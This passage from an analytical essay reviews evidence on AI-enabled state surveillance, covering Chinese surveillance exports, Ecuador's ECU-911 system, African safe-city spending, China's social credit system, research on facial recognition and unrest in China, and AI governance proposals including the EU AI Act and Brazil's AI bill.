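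Another reason for caution is that the data come largely from deals that companies or the press made public, and record a contract's value in only about 5% of cases. The category is also broad, and includes Bosch's security equipment for a bridge in China and Israeli technology that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. A purchase also does not show how a government used the product. Elections became less fair in weak democracies and autocracies that bought the technology during unrest, whether the seller was Chinese or American, though the estimate for American sellers is less precise. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control.

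They suggest that China's domestic market gave its companies an advantage. Firms that won contracts with Chinese security agencies gained access to government video to train their software, and later became more likely to export. American self-restraint explains little. Only three of the 23 US companies in the data had restricted such sales, and China's tilt towards less democratic buyers was already present before the first of them did so in 2018. Chinese foreign aid does not explain the tilt either.

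### Ecuador's ECU-911

Ecuador's national emergency system, ECU-911, became the standard example of China exporting its surveillance methods. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023), in *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, reconstructed its history from documents and interviews with officials. President Rafael Correa's government began looking for such a system in 2008. A commission studied projects in Argentina, Brazil, Britain, China, Spain and the United States, and officials saw the system that Beijing had used for the 2008 Olympics. China offered to finance an Ecuadorian version if the state-owned company CEIEC built it. The China Development Bank lent an estimated $240 million, and Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) describes the loan as backed by oil exports.

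The first centre opened in February 2012, and the network grew to 16 centres and about 6,400 cameras. By 2016, operators had answered about 62 million calls, of which 10 million were emergencies that needed a response. CEIEC wrote the software that connected the parts. Most of the equipment was Chinese, but the American company Hewlett Packard supplied the data storage, and Britain's College of Policing trained operators in video surveillance.

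In April 2019 the New York Times reported that footage from ECU-911 also went to Senain, Ecuador's intelligence agency, which had a reputation for intimidating the opposition. Jonah Kessel, one of the reporters, had been inside the agency's unmarked bunker. Ecuador Times' *Espionage to detractors of the correismo was forged from the Ecu 911* (2019) summarised the newspaper's conclusion that Correa's government had used the system to spy on its critics. LatinNews' *Ecuador terminates then resuscitates intelligence agency* records that Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, had already disbanded Senain, accusing it of spying on politicians and journalists.

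Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane reject the conclusion that China had exported an authoritarian model. They argue that the newspaper relied on Moreno's side during his feud with Correa, ignored Ecuadorians' demand for better security, and overlooked the local officials who designed the rules and ran the system. An intelligence official told them the agency seldom used the footage because it had little strategic value. For daily analysis, it used Watson, an AI product from the American company IBM.

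Their evidence for local control is persuasive. Ecuador sought out the system, took ideas from several countries and put its own staff in charge. In *The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America*, the same two researchers, Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco, compared the system with an Argentine project and found that local and Chinese actors shaped both. They concluded that governments chose Chinese suppliers for their prices rather than out of political sympathy, and that critics had forgotten the earlier role of non-Chinese suppliers.

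Their defence is much weaker on spying. The five people they quote were all current or former officials, and one of them, an intelligence official, had an obvious reason to deny domestic surveillance. He or she also admitted that the agency had access to the cameras, which supports a central part of the newspaper's story. Local control would make Ecuadorian officials responsible for any misuse of the system under Correa's government, but it does not make misuse less likely.

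The evidence that ECU-911 was an AI surveillance system under Correa is also thin. Dispatchers watched the screens, and officials denied that the system used facial recognition, although Autonomía Digital reports that the hardware was ready for it. An intelligence agency can follow a critic with an ordinary camera and someone to watch the feed, but facial recognition would let it follow thousands of people at once.

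Ecuador's dependence on CEIEC is the clearest example of China's influence. According to the officials, the company handed over the software's source code, but Ecuadorian technicians never changed it themselves. Ecuador let its support contract lapse at the start of 2019 because officials considered CEIEC's new price unreasonable. US sanctions on the company in 2020 made a new agreement harder to reach. Replacing CEIEC would mean replacing all the equipment, at great expense. In 2021 a legislator said that 17% of the cameras were past their useful life.

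### The case for buying, and the other sellers

Ecuadorian officials defend ECU-911 mainly as an emergency service and credit it with helping after the 2016 earthquake and during the pandemic. Moreno and Guillermo Lasso, the next two presidents after Correa, kept it running. Buyers elsewhere cite crime and terrorism. Chinese sellers offer low prices and complete packages, often with a loan, which appeals to governments that could not otherwise afford a system. Huawei disclaims responsibility for how governments use its technology in their security policies, according to UNAM's *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*. This is partly fair, but a company that also trains the operators and maintains the software knows more about its customers than an ordinary equipment seller does.

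The evidence that the systems reduce crime is weak. Huawei claimed that crime in the Kenyan regions its system covered fell by 46% in 2015. CSIS compared this with Kenyan police figures, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. Ecuador's government credited ECU-911 with much of the fall in murders up to 2017, but the country had also reformed its police, and violence surged from 2020 with the cameras still in place. Anaís Córdova, who worked on a study of the system for the digital-rights group Access Now, told Flores there was no evidence that more cameras bring more security (*‘We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador’*, 2022).

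American, Israeli and European firms compete with Chinese firms for the same customers. Ecuador is now adding American and Israeli technology to its Chinese infrastructure, so it has to manage its dependence on more than one foreign country.

### Contracts and spending in 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies have kept winning contracts in Latin America. Rio de Janeiro's state government agreed to buy cameras and facial recognition equipment from Hikvision and Dahua, apparently in April 2025, according to Diálogo Américas, a US military magazine. The plan covers all of the state's 92 municipalities, with 5,800 cameras for vehicles and streets. Hikvision had also supplied 21,571 police body cameras, to which the state attributed more than 500 arrests. The magazine has an interest in portraying Chinese technology as a threat, so the details need confirmation from a Brazilian source. One of its own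 experts, Thiago Guedes, who runs a data-security company, conceded that there was no technical proof that the cameras send data directly to Beijing. He was more worried that China's intelligence law obliges companies to cooperate with the state and that nobody in Brazil audits the equipment.

The most extensive recent evidence comes from Africa. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of 11 countries whose governments had together spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance of public spaces. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi, gives the largest known totals as over $470 million in Nigeria, $456 million in Mauritius and $219 million in Kenya. The true sums are probably higher because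 of secrecy about security budgets.

Nigeria's spending works out to about $2 a person and Mauritius's to about $360. Mauritius, the biggest spender per person, has a reputation as one of Africa's strongest democracies, which does not fit the idea that these systems go mainly to autocrats. In *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, Kasenally describes how the public will repay a loan from China's Export-Import Bank for the project. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* adds that the project evaded the usual oversight. A democracy can thus acquire the equipment and leave later governments to decide how to control it.

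Wakabi told CIVICUS that there was no compelling evidence that the systems had achieved their stated purpose in any of the 11 countries. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, he said, the authorities use the systems to identify and monitor activists and opposition leaders, even after protests have ended. In Mozambique, officials have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. None of the 11 countries has laws that adequately protect people's rights.

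These findings support Muggah and Walton's brief remark about exports much more than their own article did. But the researchers set out to map Chinese systems, so their study can't show whether governments would behave better with American or Israeli ones. Wakabi also mentions suppliers from Israel, South Korea and the United States. The Chinese offer differs in its financing because, as CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* explains, state banks often require borrowers to use Chinese suppliers.

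### What the article's remedies would fix

Muggah and Walton first insist that new smart-city technology must not reinforce "disproportionate surveillance that undermines basic freedoms". The rest of their advice is about security. Governments should require passwords, authentication and encryption in every internet-connected device. Cities should promote digital literacy, monitor their wireless networks for vulnerable devices and leaking data, and prepare automated responses to attacks.

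Only the limit on surveillance addresses abuse by the state. Encryption keeps outsiders from watching a camera feed, but Ecuador's intelligence agency already had access. Digital literacy helps people avoid fraud and insecure products but doesn't protect them from a camera on their street. The security measures are sensible against hackers. Britain adopted a version of the device rule in April 2024, when it banned universal default passwords on consumer products.

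Wireless monitoring could even make state abuse easier. Phones and watches are connected devices too, and a city that records where they appear could work out where their owners go. Muggah and Walton want cities to explain the monitoring to citizens, but they propose no limit on how long a city may keep the records or who may see them.

They also do not say who would decide when surveillance is disproportionate. Others are more specific. Wakabi wants independent human rights assessments before any purchase, open procurement, and scrutiny by courts and parliaments. Birch and Rodas point to Barcelona, where outside experts evaluate high-stakes algorithms before the city deploys them, and to Helsinki, which publishes a register of every algorithmic system it runs. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) favour carefully designed regulation of the trade in facial recognition, so that the technology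 can spread without helping autocrats.

Ecuador is now trying to impose limits on ECU-911, a system it already owns. A new rule on facial recognition and AI requires impact assessments, strict limits on keeping data and human oversight of algorithmic decisions. Autonomía Digital expects the rule to be hard to apply to ECU-911, whose closed software prevents independent audits. Governments are more likely to get audit access if they demand it before signing the contract, while they can still choose another supplier.

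## Predictive AI in the Global South and Muggah's policy proposals, from 2023

In March 2023, Muggah, Gabriella Seiler and Gordon LaForge published *AI and the Global South* on the commentary site Project Syndicate. In earlier texts, Muggah had asked governments to attach conditions to policing tools and connected devices. *AI and the Global South* covers predictive AI of every kind, including tools for reducing urban inequality and improving food security. It also goes further than the earlier texts, advising governments not to deploy a powerful algorithm if its effects are unknown or disputed.

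The authors say the most obvious risk is that predictive tools will strengthen the surveillance capacity of authoritarian regimes. They argue that the tools also do harm when well-meaning people use them, because biased data and poor design reproduce old inequalities, as the COMPAS scores did in American courts. Poorer countries face a further problem because they import technology that companies built for rich markets, and may use it widely before they have rules for it. The authors conclude that governments should apply the precautionary principle, and that lower- and middle-income countries should help write the rules.

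Bias and a lack of rules would justify caution in Brazil or Kenya even if AI gave dictators no advantage. The policy advice therefore doesn't depend on the claim that AI helps authoritarian regimes, but Muggah's wider argument about digital authoritarianism does. The paper supports the claim with one example, which it describes incorrectly.

### China's social credit system

China has no national social credit score, although the article says the country's social credit system uses credit histories, criminal convictions, online behaviour and other data "to assign a score to every person in the country". In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) found that the original plan did not include such a score. Officials have concentrated instead on building files that record whether people and companies comply with the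 law. According to a commentary published on GLOBALCIT, a citizenship-research site of the European University Institute, the system mostly consolidates records the government already creates, such as licences and administrative penalties.

"Social credit" is a label for several separate systems. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, distinguishes blacklists for serious legal violations, government credit reports, commercial credit ratings from technology firms, and scoring schemes run by city governments. The travel bans in Muggah's article exist, but they apply to people on blacklists, such as the courts' list of people who defy judgments. Only 19 of about 330 cities have scoring schemes.

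One of these cities, which researchers studied between 2019 and 2022 under the invented name Meritown, does resemble the article's description. Each adult in this city of a million people starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or subtract points. People in the top class get perks such as cheaper heating, while the police monitor those in the bottom class. Volunteering for 300 hours earns 50 points, exactly enough to cancel the penalty for abusing a family member. A quarter of the most severe offences are political, and two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal.

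The authors are right that social credit can be an instrument of social control, though the evidence comes from one unusually broad local scheme. But social credit is a weak example of predictive AI, because Meritown's officials apply a rulebook to agency records and reports from neighbourhood committees, and don't need an algorithm to forecast anything. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee calls the universal score "more bogeyman than reality" and thinks people should worry about more invasive kinds of surveillance.

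Xinjiang, in China's far west, would have been a better example for the article. The authorities there combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

### Whether AI surveillance strengthens autocrats

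The best statistical evidence for the claim comes from an earlier study by the economists who examined surveillance exports. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They counted the contracts that police and other security agencies in each prefecture, a unit of local government, signed with facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

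It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most equipment. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how likely unrest is and which the police can't control. Weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the measure combined facial recognition with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

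The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its standard error is about half its size, and whether it is statistically significant depends on which local conditions the economists control for. Prefectures also chose how much to buy, and those that bought more may have tightened control in other ways. The economists checked police hiring and local leaders' career incentives and found that neither explained the result. Also, only about a quarter of the events were protests, while the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The economists say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

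The economists also found that police contracts help Chinese surveillance companies. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can't pick out opponents before they act, which is the boldest promise made for it. Risk scores involve the same trade-off as live facial recognition. A low threshold leads the police to punish innocent people, who then have a grievance against the government, while a high one causes them to miss real opponents.

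In their example, a government uses a 99% accurate system to scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The system catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. If the government raised the threshold enough to give the police a manageable list, with only 100 innocent people on it, the system might miss six of the ten threats.

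Anastasopoulos and Lian add that better software won't remove the problem, because people stop doing whatever the system looks for and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. This is persuasive, but Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would flag only ten innocent people in that million. Predicting dissent that accurately may well be impossible, but the obstacle would be people's behaviour rather than the arithmetic.

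The dilemma also restrains a government only if punishing innocent people harms that government. China's mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest that the state will sometimes accept an enormous number of false positives. Repression doesn't always need prediction, either. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the episode to show how such systems lose legitimacy, but the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at such tasks, where the state has a suspect and needs to identify or find them.

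Carrozza and colleagues point to continuing protest in China as evidence that surveillance has limits. They rely on Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, whose research lead, Kevin Slaten, co-wrote the commentary. The monitor's count for the first 11 months of 2025 was 48% higher than a year earlier, according to a Sky News analysis that Tibetan Review reported. But Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than in the same months of 2025, and reported much heavier censorship.

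The monitor gathers most of its data from Chinese social media, so censorship can lower the count even if people protest just as often. When Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, two-thirds had disappeared. The fall in 2026 could mean fewer protests, fewer visible ones, or both.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The weather study can explain why police keep buying facial recognition and why the same pressures cause less trouble where police have it. But a reduction of a quarter leaves plenty of unrest, which the threshold argument helps to explain. A system that looks for known dissidents or familiar warning signs may not pick out workers who have gone unpaid. Wage protests rose by 60% before the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday. That increase doesn't refute the weather study, because protests might have risen further without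 the cameras.

Muggah and his co-authors claimed only that AI would strengthen surveillance capacity. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't show that AI keeps autocrats in power. In their commentary, Carrozza and colleagues think the danger may be greater in countries that import the technology than in China, which built its controls over decades with the help of neighbourhood committees and local police. A government without such a network can now buy part of the capability ready-made. This view fits the concern with the Global South in Muggah's article, though the commentary supports it with reasoning rather than measurements.

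### The precautionary principle and moratoriums

The article warns against letting officials deploy AI first and "ask for forgiveness" later. It approvingly cites calls by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and others for moratoriums on adopting AI systems until ethical and human rights frameworks catch up. The UN's call was narrower. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then high commissioner, asked for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards were in place. Such a moratorium could easily cover live facial recognition but hardly a model that forecasts floods.

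Without the limit to serious risks, the rule is too broad to work. People dispute the effects of almost every important technology, and the article doesn't say how much disagreement is enough or who decides. The rule could also stop governments from finding out what a tool does. A randomised trial of crime prediction, which Muggah has wanted since 2019, requires police to use the software on real streets. CrimeRadar would have broken the rule, since Igarapé released the app without first establishing its effects.

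Waiting can also harm the people the rule should protect. A health ministry with few doctors may gain more from a forecast of disease outbreaks than a rich country's ministry would, and people may die while it waits for a legal framework. Muggah and his co-authors write that predictive tools hold "tremendous promise for cash-strapped governments", but they warn that careless imports could easily do more harm than good, which is true of some tools and not of others.

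*Responsible and Safe AI* (Neaher, Laforge and colleagues, 2024), a primer for policymakers that Muggah co-wrote a year later, gives a better reply. It argues that if a badly governed system injures people, the backlash can halt adoption altogether, so protecting people helps useful tools spread. It also suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under supervision before releasing it. Sandboxes would let governments run the trials that a strict precautionary rule prevents.

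### What the task force recommended

The article also announced a Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Development, which the Igarapé Institute set up with New America, a Washington think tank, to agree on first principles for the Global South. It had 15 members, including, according to Igarapé, a director at the OECD and the Nobel laureate who is chief executive of the news site Rappler. The primer and *Technical Notes* (Muggah, Seiler and LaForge, 2024) both draw on the task force's discussions, and *Technical Notes* gives more detailed advice.

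The most useful recommendations concern how governments buy these systems. Governments would write minimum ethical standards into each call for bids and reject products that fall short. They would assess a system's likely impact and let the public review the purchase. They would also rank uses by risk and require outside certification for the riskiest. International lenders would help governments that couldn't afford the audits. Much of this extends the five requirements for CrimeRadar to other public buyers and applies before they sign a contract.

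In the notes, Muggah and colleagues also recommend auditing very complex models with "what-if" tests, because publishing such a model's mathematics explains little about its behaviour. In these tests, an auditor alters the input and observes how the output changes. For example, the auditor could change only the neighbourhood in a person's file and see whether the risk score changes.

The task force excluded data collection, including privacy, from its work because, according to a footnote, time was short and others had already written a great deal about it. This is a serious omission for a group concerned with public security, because whether the police may scan everyone's face is a more basic question than how well the software analyses the scans. On crime prediction, the notes repeat the 2019 finding that the evidence is mixed, and again call for randomised trials. They describe CrimeRadar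 but don't mention the trial that Igarapé had planned in Santa Catarina.

Enforcement is also difficult. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* warns that many countries in the region lack the expertise and resources to audit AI systems or enforce compliance. The notes propose a hub where governments could share what they know about products. This would help them choose suppliers, but it would help less with supervising them.

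The authors' complaint about who writes the rules has good support. Igarapé Institute's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024) counted 473 AI policies worldwide up to December 2023, of which 207 came from Western Europe, 26 from Latin America and 11 from Africa. But it classed only ten of the 473 as binding agreements. The main shortage was of binding agreements, and a task force that added more principles would not address it.

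The 2024 primer and notes are milder than the article, and neither repeats its call for moratoriums. The notes advise governments to weigh the risks and benefits of each application when deciding how much training to require, and warn that complicated laws could deter vendors from poorer countries. The primer includes limits on facial recognition and on AI in law enforcement, but only as options for governments. Both texts came out of group discussions, so the change may reflect compromise and doesn't establish that Muggah has abandoned the idea of a moratorium.

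### European law and Brazil's AI bill

The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when the article appeared, and the authors welcomed its plan to block uses resembling China's social credit system. The final law bans particular uses and regulates others according to risk, but it is less cautious than the authors' own rule because it doesn't make governments wait until they know a system's effects. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, along with most live facial recognition by police in public places.

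The primer lists biometric identification among the banned uses without qualification, but the ban has large exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow these uses, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, and the Act as a whole exempts national security. The Act also doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems whose use it prohibits at home, a significant gap for countries that import their technology.

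Brazil's AI bill follows the European approach of regulating by risk. New America's *Bridging the AI Governance Divide* (2024), a joint paper with Igarapé, warns that rules written for rich countries may suit others badly because their institutions and social conditions differ. Brazilian politics has also shaped the bill. A legal commission prepared the original draft, which included individual rights, and in December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a looser version to encourage innovation.

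The Senate approved its text in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The text bans software that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime from their personality or past behaviour. It also bans live facial recognition in public places, but allows it for recapturing fugitives and executing arrest warrants. Those are the main purposes of São Paulo's Smart Sampa, and the wording appears to cover even warrants for unpaid child support. Under the rule in Muggah's 2023 article, São Paulo would have had to establish what the system does before switching it on. Neither the Senate's text nor the European Act requires police to show that facial recognition reduces crime.
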